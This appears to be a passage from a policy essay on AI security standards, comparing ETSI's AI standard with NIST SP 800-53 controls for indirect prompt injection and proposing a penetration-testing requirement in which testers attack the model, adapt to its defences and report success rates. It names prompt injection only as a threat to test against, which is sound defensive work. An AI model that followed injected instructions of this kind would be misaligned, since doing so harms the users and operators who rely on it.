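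However, a new standard doesn't necessarily cover attacks better than an old catalogue. ETSI wrote its standard specifically for AI, but none of its provisions names indirect prompt injection. Kressel and colleagues found six controls for it in SP 800-53. Neither document states how to test whether the measures work. Including such a test therefore matters more than whether the catalogue is old or new.

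The two approaches can also be combined, since NIST has invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks. For example, an enhancement to the penetration testing control could require testers to attack the model as well as the network, adapt to the model's defences, and report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Assessors would keep their numbering and methods, and the retailer could pass the requirement on to its supplier.

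Speed remains a problem, since NIST argued in June for updating AI safeguards continuously but its own overlays will take at least two years to go from concept paper to final text. NIST plans to release the finished overlays online in several data formats as well as in reports, which should make them easier to amend. The requirement to test could then stay the same for years, while NIST or an outside group makes monthly revisions to a separate file listing the attacks to try.
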